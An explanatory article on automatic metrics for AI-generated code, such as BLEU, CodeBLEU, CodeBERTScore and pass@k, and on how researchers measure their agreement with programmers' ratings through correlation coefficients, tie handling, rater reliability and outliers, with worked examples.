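# How well code metrics agree with programmers' judgements of generated programs

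## The metrics and the judgements they are compared with

In research on AI code generation, a code metric is an automatically computed score that stands in for a programmer's judgement of a generated program, called the *candidate*. Most metrics either compare the candidate with a *reference*, a known correct solution usually written by a person, or run it on tests that check its output for chosen inputs. Researchers use the scores to rank language models and to track a model's progress during training.

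Published studies report correlations between such scores and programmers' judgements that run from near zero to above 0.9. The range is partly due to differences in what the studies compared. The metrics include counts of shared characters and counts of passed tests. Some programmers were asked whether two methods do the same thing, and others whether they would bother to repair a faulty one.

### Why researchers want a substitute

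Rating programs by hand is too slow for a team that is training a model and wants a score every few hours. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, studied tools that translate Java into C#. They needed 2,250 scores for translated methods, which took about 45 hours, or 72 seconds each. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, wanted to compare 85 sets of answers to 472 small Python problems. If all the sets had been independent, programmers would have had to rate more than 40,000 snippets, each at least three times. At 72 seconds a rating, that would have taken about 2,400 hours, or a year of one person's work. They avoided this by building 80 of the 85 sets from recombined answers by five real models.

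Machine translation researchers had faced the same problem and developed BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which scores a translation higher the closer it is to what professional translators wrote. Papineni (2002), one of BLEU's inventors, treats an automatic metric as a predictor of human judgement and measures the metric's quality by its correlation with that judgement. BLEU came to programming with statistical translation systems, which researchers began applying to source code in the early 2010s. One such tool, lpSMT, split Java methods into tokens (names, brackets, operators) and translated them phrase by phrase into C#. Its output looked much like the C# that developers had written, but Tran and colleagues report that 65.5% of its methods did the wrong thing. When they wrote, nobody had checked whether BLEU worked for code. Researchers nevertheless went on to use it for models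 that write programs from English descriptions. Evtikhiev and Sokolov list thirteen such papers and systems from 2016 to 2022, ten of which report BLEU.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that even in translation, the task BLEU was designed for, a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better result. Both problems are worse for code. Swapping two phrases in a sentence often does little harm, while the same swap usually breaks a program. A programming task also has many correct solutions that look nothing like each other, which is the main objection that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, raise against every score that depends on matching a reference.

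### Scores that compare text

A small case shows how the scores work. The task is to return the mean of a list of numbers, `xs`. Here are the reference, a wrong candidate and a correct one (which assumes that the program has imported Python's `statistics` module):

```
reference:  return sum(xs) / len(xs)
wrong:      return sum(xs) * len(xs)
correct:    return statistics.mean(xs)
```

The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the candidate is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Both candidates here get 0. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) call the average exact-match score over a test set "perfect accuracy" and object that it is too strict.

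BLEU gives partial credit. It counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens, for n from 1 to 4. For each n, the precision $p_n$ is the number of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. The count has a ceiling, known as clipping: an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference. A candidate that consisted of `xs` four times over would score 2 out of 4 on single tokens, since the reference holds `xs` twice. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, times a brevity penalty BP for candidates shorter than the reference:

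$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here the candidate is $c$ tokens long and the reference $r$. The penalty is needed because a precision alone would favour a candidate of two or three safe tokens. (The appendix of Evtikhiev and Sokolov divides by the reference's n-grams, which would turn the precision into a recall. This is a slip in the write-up, as they computed their scores with a standard package. The review by Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, has the right denominator, though it leaves out the clipping.)

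With every name, bracket, dot and operator as its own token, the reference and the wrong candidate have ten tokens each and the correct candidate has seven. The counts are:

| n-gram length | Wrong candidate, matches | Correct candidate, matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

The wrong candidate's four precisions multiply to 0.1875. Its BLEU is the fourth root of that product, 0.66, because there is no brevity penalty. The correct candidate shares `return` and `(xs)` with the reference but has no run of four tokens in common with it, so its four-token precision is 0. That makes the geometric mean of its precisions, and therefore its BLEU, 0.

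The same effect occurs in real output. Tran and colleagues show a constructor that lpSMT translated with one curly bracket in the wrong place. The translation does not compile, but its BLEU score is 0.673.

Some of these numbers depend on choices that papers do not always report. *Smoothing* replaces a zero count with a small number, which would raise the correct candidate's score slightly above 0. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that without smoothing, a candidate that matches a seven-token reference except for the fourth token scores 0. How the code is split into tokens matters even more. If it is split only at spaces, the reference becomes four tokens, the wrong candidate no longer shares any run of three tokens with it, and the wrong candidate's BLEU falls from 0.66 to 0, the same as the correct candidate's. In a study by Tran and colleagues, a translated method that earned the top mark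 from their rater had a BLEU of 0.4, partly because it used a different kind of loop and partly because a space was missing before a bracket.

BLEU was also designed to score a whole test set. The standard version sums the matches and the totals over all candidates before dividing, so a model's BLEU is not the average of its programs' BLEU scores. BLEU doesn't check the order in which the matched pieces appear. Against the reference "A B C D", the candidates "A B E C D" and "C D E A B" get the same score. This is a problem if, for example, A B opens a file and C D closes it, because the second candidate would close the file before opening it.

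ROUGE-L does attend to order. It comes from *ROUGE* (2004), a package of overlap measures for summaries, and rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the candidate's length gives a precision $P$, dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall $R$, and the score combines them:

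$$P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{c},\qquad R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{r},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{R+\beta^2P}$$

With the usual $\beta=1$, this is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. The wrong candidate shares nine of ten tokens with the reference, so $P$ and $R$ are both 0.9 and ROUGE-L is 0.90. The correct candidate shares `return`, `(`, `xs` and `)`, so $P=4/7$, $R=4/10$ and ROUGE-L is 0.47.

METEOR, which also comes from machine translation, matches the words of two texts in stages, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from WordNet (a database of English word meanings), and finally phrases from a table of paraphrases. It then computes a weighted mean $F_{\text{mean}}$ of precision and recall, and lowers it when the matched words are split into many chunks: $\text{METEOR}=F_{\text{mean}}\cdot(1-\text{penalty})$. The later stages were designed for English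 prose, and English synonyms are little help in judging whether dividing `sum` by `len` is equivalent to calling `mean`.

ChrF drops tokens altogether and works on characters, leaving out spaces. It computes precision and recall for runs of one to six characters, averages each over the six lengths, and combines the averages by the same formula as ROUGE-L, usually with $\beta=2$, which gives recall more weight. Because it works on characters, it needs no decision about how to cut up the code, and near-identical names such as `idx` and `index` earn something. Edit similarity is also a matter of characters. It is

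$$1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The wrong candidate is one replacement away from a reference of 24 characters. The correct one needs 11 edits, and it has 26 characters.

| Score | Wrong: `sum(xs) * len(xs)` | Correct: `statistics.mean(xs)` |
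|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.66 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| ChrF | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Edit similarity | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Every metric that scores the two candidates differently ranks the incorrect one higher. One can always find such a pair, so the example doesn't show how often the metrics misrank real output. It does show that a text score can be high because the candidate takes the same approach as the reference, even when a single wrong token makes its answer wrong.

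### Scores that compare structure or meaning

Several metrics try to look past the surface. The best known is CodeBLEU, by Ren and colleagues, a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The first part is ordinary BLEU. $\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}$ compares only single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `return` or `int`, five times the weight of other tokens. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares syntax trees, which represent the programs' grammatical structure. It is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the candidate, after the leaves are removed so that names do not affect the score. $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ is the share of the reference's data flows that the candidate also has. The data flows form a graph with variables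 as nodes and an arrow wherever one variable takes its value from another, and the variables are renamed by order of appearance before the comparison.

Ren and colleagues justify the data-flow part of CodeBLEU with a function for the mean of an array, in which the candidate returns `x` instead of `y`. BLEU is 95.47 out of 100 and the tree match is 100, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from the wrong variable. In another example, the candidate has a wrong return type, a variable used under the wrong name, a constant of the wrong type and a missing bracket. It scores 75.43 on BLEU, 74.91 on keyword-weighted BLEU, 61.90 on the tree match (13 of 21 sub-trees) and 66.67 on the data-flow match (2 of 3 data flows). Equal weights give a combined score of 69.73, somewhat below plain BLEU. For general use, Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which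 give most of the weight to the tree and data-flow matches. They chose these weights because the resulting scores agreed best with their own raters' average scores for a few systems.

The structural parts do not detect the error in the faulty mean. An operator is a leaf of the tree, so under this definition the tree match stays at 1 when `/` is changed to `*`. The variable `xs` is used in the same places in both programs, so the data-flow match is also 1. The keyword-weighted part is 13/14, because `return` counts five times and only the operator fails to match. With the recommended weights, CodeBLEU is about 0.96, well above the plain BLEU of 0.66. Both structural parts also divide by what is in the reference, so even a lot of extra code in the candidate does not lower them.

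RUBY, which Tran and colleagues proposed as a replacement for BLEU, uses the deepest representation that it can get. At the top is the program dependence graph, which records which statements depend on the data or the decisions of which others. If the candidate is too broken for such a graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, and if it does not even parse, sequences of tokens:

$$\text{RUBY}=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\text{GED}}{\text{size}(G_R)+\text{size}(G_C)} & \text{if both graphs exist}\\[2ex]1-\dfrac{\text{TED}}{\text{size}(T_R)+\text{size}(T_C)} & \text{else, if both trees exist}\\[2ex]1-\dfrac{\text{SED}}{\max(\text{length}_R,\text{length}_C)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

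GED, TED and SED are edit distances between graphs, trees and token sequences, and the subscripts stand for reference and candidate. (An exact graph edit distance is too expensive to compute in general, so they use an approximation.)

How often the fallback happens depends on the model. Of 375 methods from lpSMT, only 75 yielded a graph and 123 a tree, which leaves two thirds to the token comparison. For mppSMT, a tool that respects syntax, 239 yielded a graph and 292 a tree. An average RUBY score therefore mixes three measures, in proportions that change with the quality of the code. The measures also differ slightly in scale. If a replacement counts as one edit, two equally long token sequences with nothing in common score 0, while two trees of identical shape with every node different score 0.5.

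A more recent approach leaves the comparison to a neural network. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, start from CodeBERT, a model trained on large amounts of source code, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The procedure is as follows. Put the task description in front of the reference and run the model on the whole; do the same with the candidate. Discard the vectors of the description, and also those of punctuation and brackets, though not of arithmetic operators. Compute the cosine similarity (the closeness of direction, at most 1) between every remaining vector of the reference and every remaining vector of the candidate. Then let each token keep only its best match on the other side:

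$$P=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j}\max_i\,\text{sim}(y_i,\hat y_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_j\,\text{sim}(y_i,\hat y_j)$$

Here $y$ is the reference and $\hat y$ the candidate. The final score is either $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$ or $F_3=10PR/(9P+R)$, in which recall counts for more.

This lets different names match. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, the reference looks up the position of an item in a list, one candidate does the same with a differently written loop, and another only reports whether the item is there. CodeBERTScore is higher for the correct candidate, while BLEU and CrystalBLEU, a BLEU variant that skips the 500 most common n-grams, are higher for the wrong one. But soft matching can also pair code that behaves differently. Zhou and colleagues offer `shutil.rmtree(folder)` and `os.rmdir(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder, and the vectors do align them, although in Python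 the second call fails unless the folder is empty. Randomly paired, unrelated Java programs have an average CodeBERTScore of 0.78, so a score of 0.8 means almost nothing until one rescales it with $(\text{score}-0.78)/(1-0.78)$. Rescaling does not change the order of the candidates.

All these metrics need a reference. In a newer family of metrics, a language model reads the candidate and scores it, with or without a reference.

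### Running the program

Another method runs the candidate instead of examining its text. Each test specifies an input and the expected output, and a candidate counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. By this standard, `statistics.mean(xs)` is right for computing a mean and `sum(xs) * len(xs)` is wrong, regardless of how the code looks.

Because language models answer differently each time, researchers draw several candidates per problem. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes all the tests. An earlier method drew exactly k candidates and noted whether any passed, which made the result jumpy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute

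$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction's denominator, $\binom{n}{k}$, is the number of ways to pick k of the n candidates, and its numerator, $\binom{n-c}{k}$, is the number of those picks that contain only failures. One minus the fraction is the share of picks with at least one success, and the metric is the average of this share over all problems. For k = 1, the share is c/n, the plain pass rate.

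*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 candidates pass. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948. The guide prints 0.94, which matches the shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$, a biased estimate that Chen and colleagues warn against. The difference is small here but grows when the number of candidates, n, is not much larger than k.

Chen and colleagues argue that generated code should be judged by tests because developers judge code this way, with most organisations accepting new code only if it passes. The field has largely followed them. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, uses pass@1 as its main score. It uses CodeBLEU only as a smooth signal of whether training is stable, not to choose between models.

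Tests are also a reference, but for behaviour rather than text, and they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. If the only test for the mean is a list containing just the number 5, the wrong candidate returns 5 times 1, which is also 5, and passes. If another test requires the division-by-zero error that the reference raises on an empty list, the correct candidate fails because it raises a different error. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that test-based scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests and apply only to code that can run. The number of tests also varies widely. HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues published, has 7.7 tests per problem. An extended version has 774.8, by the count of Paul and colleagues.

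Tests also take work to write, and unknown code should be run in an isolated environment. Pass-or-fail results don't distinguish between better and worse failures. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of removing the empty (`None`) values from a dictionary. One candidate has the right filtering logic but an extra bracket, and another simply lists all the values. Both fail every test, but any programmer would prefer the first.

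### What the raters judge

That last remark rests on a particular idea of quality, namely how much work a candidate saves. Raters in these studies have answered several different questions, and the answers often go under similar names. Two scales, both from 0 to 4, look interchangeable until one reads the descriptions:

| Score | Tran and colleagues: C# methods translated from Java | Evtikhiev and Sokolov: Python written from a description |
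|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same functionality as the reference, usable unchanged | Very helpful, solves the problem |
| 3 | Seems correct; needs small repairs, which the rater would make | Helpful, needs a slight change |
| 2 | Rater cannot decide whether to reuse it | Needs large changes but is still useful |
| 1 | Seems incorrect; parts are reusable, but the rater would not fix it | Relevant, though starting from scratch is easier |
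| 0 | Totally incorrect, better rewritten | Irrelevant, no help |

Only the top step of what Tran and colleagues call a semantic score is about whether two methods do the same thing. They could find no workable guideline for degrees of functional similarity, so below 4 they asked about willingness to reuse the code, assuming that people are more willing to fix code that is closer to right. A score of 2 on their scale means that the rater was undecided, while on Evtikhiev and Sokolov's scale it means that the code is useful but needs heavy repair. The top scores also differ. Tran and colleagues require the candidate to do the same thing as the reference, while Evtikhiev and Sokolov require it to solve the stated problem, which it can do without matching the reference.

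The rating conditions also differed. For Tran and colleagues, one developer with more than eight years of Java and C# experience scored the code with the Java original and the human-written C# in view. Seeing the reference might lead a rater to mark down an unusual solution, though this rater did not do so for the unfamiliar loop. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had sixteen participants rate solutions to short Python problems, three of them with under two years of Python experience. The participants saw one snippet at a time and did not know which were human-written references and which were model output. For a second set, programs that implement cards from the game Hearthstone, four raters saw a picture of each card and judged whether the code represented it correctly, which is closer to rating correctness than helpfulness.

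Other studies do not specify what the judges were meant to assess. Ren and colleagues had ten judges rate programs from 1, "very bad", to 5, "very good", and the paper states no other criterion. Some of the judges evidently looked for a match with the expected answer, since the paper explains the ratings that way for the bug-fixing task, where there is usually only one natural repair.

The names for these judgements also change as data are reused. Zhou and colleagues reused Evtikhiev and Sokolov's Python ratings and reported their own metric's correlation with "human preference", although no rater had compared two candidates and picked one, which is what expressing a preference ordinarily means. Such a choice shows which candidate the rater thinks is better but not how good either is, since both may be useless. Readability is a separate judgement of how easily another person can follow the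 code, and a correct program may be hard to read.

Whether a metric's score is wrong depends on what the raters were asked. A programmer asked whether the faulty mean does the same as the reference must say no, so its ROUGE-L of 0.90 is far too high. If asked how helpful it is, the same programmer could reasonably give it 3 out of 4, because only one character needs changing, and 0.90 is then not far off. `statistics.mean(xs)` deserves full marks for function and helpfulness, and probably for readability too, so its low text scores are wrong whichever of these the raters judged.

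Averages can also hide how often a model solves a problem. Evtikhiev and Sokolov illustrate this with a task to join three strings. A weak model's worthless answer, which built a set from the wrong strings, had a BLEU score of 48.09 out of 100, and a better model's correct answer scored 100. If every answer from one model scored 50 and was about as bad as that set, and another model's answers scored 0 half the time and 100 the other half, their averages would be equal. But the first model would solve nothing, and the second would solve half its problems. Similarly, a mean of 2 on the helpfulness scale may come from a model whose every answer needs heavy repair, or from one that alternates between perfect and irrelevant answers.

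## How agreement between a metric and human raters is measured

Researchers usually express the agreement between a metric and a group of raters as a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together), with 0 meaning no relation. Its value depends on the formula, on whether researchers compare whole models or single programs, on how many people rated each program, and on how much the programs differ in quality. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, finds that validation studies use different correlation measures and significance tests, vary in the quality of their ratings, and often reach conflicting results. Most methods for measuring agreement come from machine translation, where the annual conference WMT has run a contest between metrics since the late 2000s.

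### Four coefficients

Suppose that two problems have two candidates each:

| Candidate | Metric score | Rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, first | 0.8 | 4 |
| Problem 1, second | 0.9 | 3 |
| Problem 2, first | 0.2 | 1 |
| Problem 2, second | 0.3 | 0 |

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

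Here $x_i$ is a candidate's metric score, $y_i$ is its rating, and bars denote averages. A candidate raises $r$ if its score and rating lie on the same side of their averages, and candidates far from both averages affect $r$ most. In the example, $r$ is 0.88.

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks. A metric that puts the candidates in the raters' order gets 1, however unevenly its scores are spaced. In the example every candidate is one rank off. With $d$ for the difference in rank and $n$ for the number of candidates, the formula without ties is

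$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 4}{4\cdot 15}=0.6$$

Kendall's $\tau$ looks at candidates two at a time. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters agree on which candidate is better, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Four of the six pairs in the example are concordant, so $\tau$ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

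The same four candidates therefore give 0.88, 0.60 or 0.33, depending on the coefficient. Kendall's values tend to be the lowest. If scores and ratings jointly follow a bell curve, then $\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, and a Pearson correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.41. Comparing figures across coefficients can therefore make metrics appear to have improved when they haven't. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, collected better ratings for translations from the 2013 WMT contest and concluded that the metrics were performing better than people had believed. METEOR had a $\tau$ of 0.324 in the contest and an $r$ of 0.484 on the new ratings. By the formula above, an $r$ of 0.484 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.322, so the change of coefficient could explain the whole gain.

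Pearson's $r$ treats all steps on the rating scale as equal, which is doubtful for a helpfulness scale. The step from 0 to 1 separates useless code from code that is still easier to rewrite than repair, while the step from 3 to 4 separates code that needs a small repair from code that needs none. Rank coefficients avoid this assumption but ignore the size of errors. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, show two translation metrics with the same Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.965 but Pearson correlations of 0.881 and 0.971, mostly because they score the worst system differently. Spearman's $\rho$ also heavily penalizes a metric for swapping two systems of almost equal quality. WMT replaced $\rho$ with Pearson's $r$ in 2014 (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, *Tangled up in BLEU*, 2020).

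When one of the two quantities has only two values, such as pass and fail, researchers can use the point-biserial correlation. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, uses it to compare CodeBERTScore with test results. It is Pearson's $r$ with fail coded as 0 and pass as 1, which simplifies to

$$r_{pb}=\frac{\bar x_{\text{pass}}-\bar x_{\text{fail}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

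where $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $p$ is the share of candidates that pass. The coefficient rewards a wide gap between the average scores of passing and failing programs. It also depends on the pass rate. If passing programs average 0.7, failing ones 0.5, and $s$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.5 when half the programs pass and 0.3 when a tenth of them do. Nor can it normally reach 1. A metric with bell-shaped scores that put every passing program above every failing one would get 0.80 at a pass rate of one half and 0.58 at one tenth.

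### Ties

The formula for $\tau$ above leaves out every pair with equal ratings or equal scores. This is the version that Zhou and colleagues give for CodeBERTScore. On a five-point scale equal ratings are common, and leaving them out can hide a metric's faults. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, illustrate this with six items, of which raters find four equally worthless:

| | Items 1–4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | $\tau$, ties left out | $\tau_b$ | Pairwise accuracy |
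|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Metric 1 gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Metric 2 finds differences in six pairs where the raters saw none, yet it has a perfect $\tau$. The common variant $\tau_b$ does count ties, but only in the denominator:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

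Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as tied. Pairs tied only in the ratings ($T_h$) or only in the metric ($T_m$) therefore count as errors. Because a metric with many decimal places almost never produces an exact tie, Deutsch and colleagues add a calibration step that treats very close scores as equal, using the threshold that gives the best agreement with the ratings. The machine translation conference WMT used four versions of Kendall's $\tau$ between 2010 and 2022.

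Code metrics vary greatly in how often they tie. Naik compared the outputs of ten models on the same problems and found ties in 98.8% of pairs for exact match, 47.8% for CrystalBLEU, 16.8% for BLEU and 3.7% for ChrF. If a study drops tied pairs, it evaluates exact match on about one pair in eighty. In each of those pairs, one candidate is identical to the reference and the other is not, so raters will nearly always accept the candidate that exact match scores higher. Its $\tau$ could therefore be close to 1 even though it ties on the other 79 pairs.

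A related difficulty arises when a study computes a correlation for each programming problem and averages the results. The correlation is undefined if all candidates for a problem have the same score or the same rating, and researchers usually skip such problems. Deutsch and colleagues show that skipping can raise a metric's average. They rounded the scores of one leading translation metric to a few values. This excluded many of the hardest groups of translations, and the metric's average correlation rose by a large margin. Averages for two code metrics are comparable only if they cover the same problems.

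### Whole models, single programs, single problems

In the four-candidate example, the metric gives the worse candidate a higher score in both problems, so its correlation with the ratings within each problem is −1. The pooled correlations are positive because the metric gives both candidates for problem 1 high scores, and the raters also liked them better than the two for problem 2. The scores therefore show which problem has the better answers, but anyone using them to choose between two answers to the same problem would pick the worse one.

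A metric can correlate with human ratings across a whole dataset even if it can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones for the same input. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined 26 translation metrics, including one that uses only the source text and one that uses only the reference. These two give every translation of a sentence the same score. Yet across all English–German translations in the 2024 WMT contest, their Pearson correlations with the ratings were 0.26 and 0.25, higher than BLEU's 0.15 and ChrF's 0.14. Among translations of the same sentence, their correlations were 0, compared with 0.20 for BLEU and 0.22 for ChrF. Similarly, a program that estimated a coding task's difficulty from its description alone could get a respectable correlation across all tasks.

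A study can therefore measure agreement in several ways:

- Model-level agreement compares each model's average score with its average rating, so five models give five points.
- Pooled program-level agreement treats every candidate as a point, whatever its problem.
- Within-problem agreement compares only candidates for the same problem, and then averages over problems.
- Within-model agreement compares only the programs of one model, across problems, and then averages over models.

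A team choosing between models needs a metric that ranks models as raters do, while a tool that picks the best of ten candidates needs one that ranks candidates for the same task as raters do. Pooled agreement matters for a tool that flags doubtful programs across a whole project. It is not always clear which kind of agreement a paper reports. Zhou and colleagues restrict their Kendall comparisons to candidates for the same question, but their formula for Pearson's $r$ covers the whole dataset, so their results table combines two kinds of agreement. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports within-item $\tau$, pooled $\tau$ and pairwise accuracy side by side, so readers can see whether they differ.

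Within-problem correlations are noisy because each is computed from few candidates. With two candidates and no ties, the result can only be 1 or −1. With five, of which four are perfect and one has a trivial flaw, Pearson's $r$ treats the flaw as an extreme value. Dilanni and Deutsch propose taking the differences in score and in rating between candidates for the same problem, then computing one Pearson correlation over the differences from all problems. The subtraction cancels out the problem's difficulty. For the four candidates above, this gives the correct result of −1.

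Model-level correlations tend to be much higher than program-level ones because averaging reduces noise. If a metric's error on a single program is typically 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, its error on the average of 400 programs is about 0.3/√400, or 0.015, provided that the errors are independent. A metric that is unreliable on single programs can therefore still rank models correctly. But averaging does not reduce an error that all of a model's programs share. If one model writes loops where the references use library calls, its programs will get too low a score from a text metric on every problem, and adding more problems will not correct the average.

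The small number of models also makes the correlation unreliable. With five models and no relation between metric and ratings, Pearson's $r$ falls beyond ±0.88 by chance about one time in twenty. With ten models, the threshold is ±0.63.

### How far the raters agree with each other

A metric can't agree with raters better than their own consistency allows. One common measure of consistency is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of identical judgements for chance:

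$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two programmers agree in 70% of cases ($p_o$) on whether a program is usable, and would agree in 50% by chance ($p_e$), kappa is 0.4. Translation judgements are often less consistent. Graham and colleagues cite kappas of 0.075 to 0.324 for paid online workers in the 2013 contest and 0.315 to 0.457 for researchers. Because raters contradicted each other so often, even a perfect metric could have scored at most 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the language pair.

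For correlations the more useful quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between programs and would show up again with new raters. Researchers can estimate it by collecting two independent sets of ratings and correlating them. Noise in either the metric or the ratings lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{metric}}\cdot\text{reliability}_{\text{ratings}}}$$

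A text metric always returns the same score for the same program, so its reliability is 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is √0.5, about 0.71, even for a metric that perfectly predicts the average opinion of all programmers. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then mean a true correlation of about 0.71.

More ratings per item raise the reliability. Graham and colleagues had online workers rate 280 Spanish–English translations about 40 times each, then repeated the whole exercise. The correlation between the two rounds grew with the number of ratings they averaged. The last column is the ceiling that follows from it:

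| Ratings per translation | Correlation between the two rounds | Ceiling for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These values closely follow the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of $N$ ratings from the reliability $R_1$ of a single rating: $R_N=N R_1/(1+(N-1)R_1)$. With $R_1=0.41$, it gives 0.91 for 15 ratings. Graham and colleagues concluded that about 15 ratings per item are enough to evaluate metrics on individual translations.

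That advice has shaped research on code. Evtikhiev and Sokolov decided against a program-level analysis because they had only about 4.5 grades per Python snippet, fewer than the recommended 15. They credit the number to Mathur and colleagues, but it comes from the earlier paper, which Mathur co-wrote. The decision was probably too cautious. If programmers' grades were as noisy as those of the online workers, 4.5 grades would have a reliability of about 0.76, which would limit the observed correlation to 0.87. A true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.52, which is still informative across two thousand snippets. Fifteen ratings matter more for a claim about a single program. Significance tests may require even more ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing*, find that even five to ten responses per item are too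 few with many common metrics.

Studies also have to combine several grades into one. The simplest method is to take the mean. Before averaging, Graham and colleagues standardised each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, so that strict and lenient raters count alike. Evtikhiev and Sokolov used the M-MSR algorithm, which estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement and then takes a weighted vote. The choice of method can change the result. Grades of 0, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 2.75 and a median of 3.5, while a vote with equal weights gives 4. That vote ignores the rater who thought the program was useless, even if that rater had spotted a bug the others missed. No method of combining grades removes a bias that all the raters share.

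### Outliers and narrow ranges

A single very bad model can produce a high model-level correlation. Suppose that five models have average ratings of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 out of 100, and metric scores of 32, 30, 33, 30 and 32. Pearson's $r$ is exactly 0. Adding a sixth model with a rating of 10 and a metric score of 12 raises it to 0.98. The metric now separates the broken model from the working ones, a difference that is obvious without a metric, but its scores still don't show which of the five working models is best.

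Mathur and colleagues found in the results of the 2019 WMT contest that one or two outlying systems can change a metric's correlation with human scores. Among 22 English–German systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97, which fell to 0.81 when two outliers were removed. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation. In Gujarati–English, most metrics had overrated one poor system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

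Their rule for finding outliers uses medians, because an extreme value distorts the mean and the standard deviation that would be needed to detect it. For human scores $s$ they compute

$$z=\frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483\cdot\text{median}\left(|s-\text{median}(s)|\right)}$$

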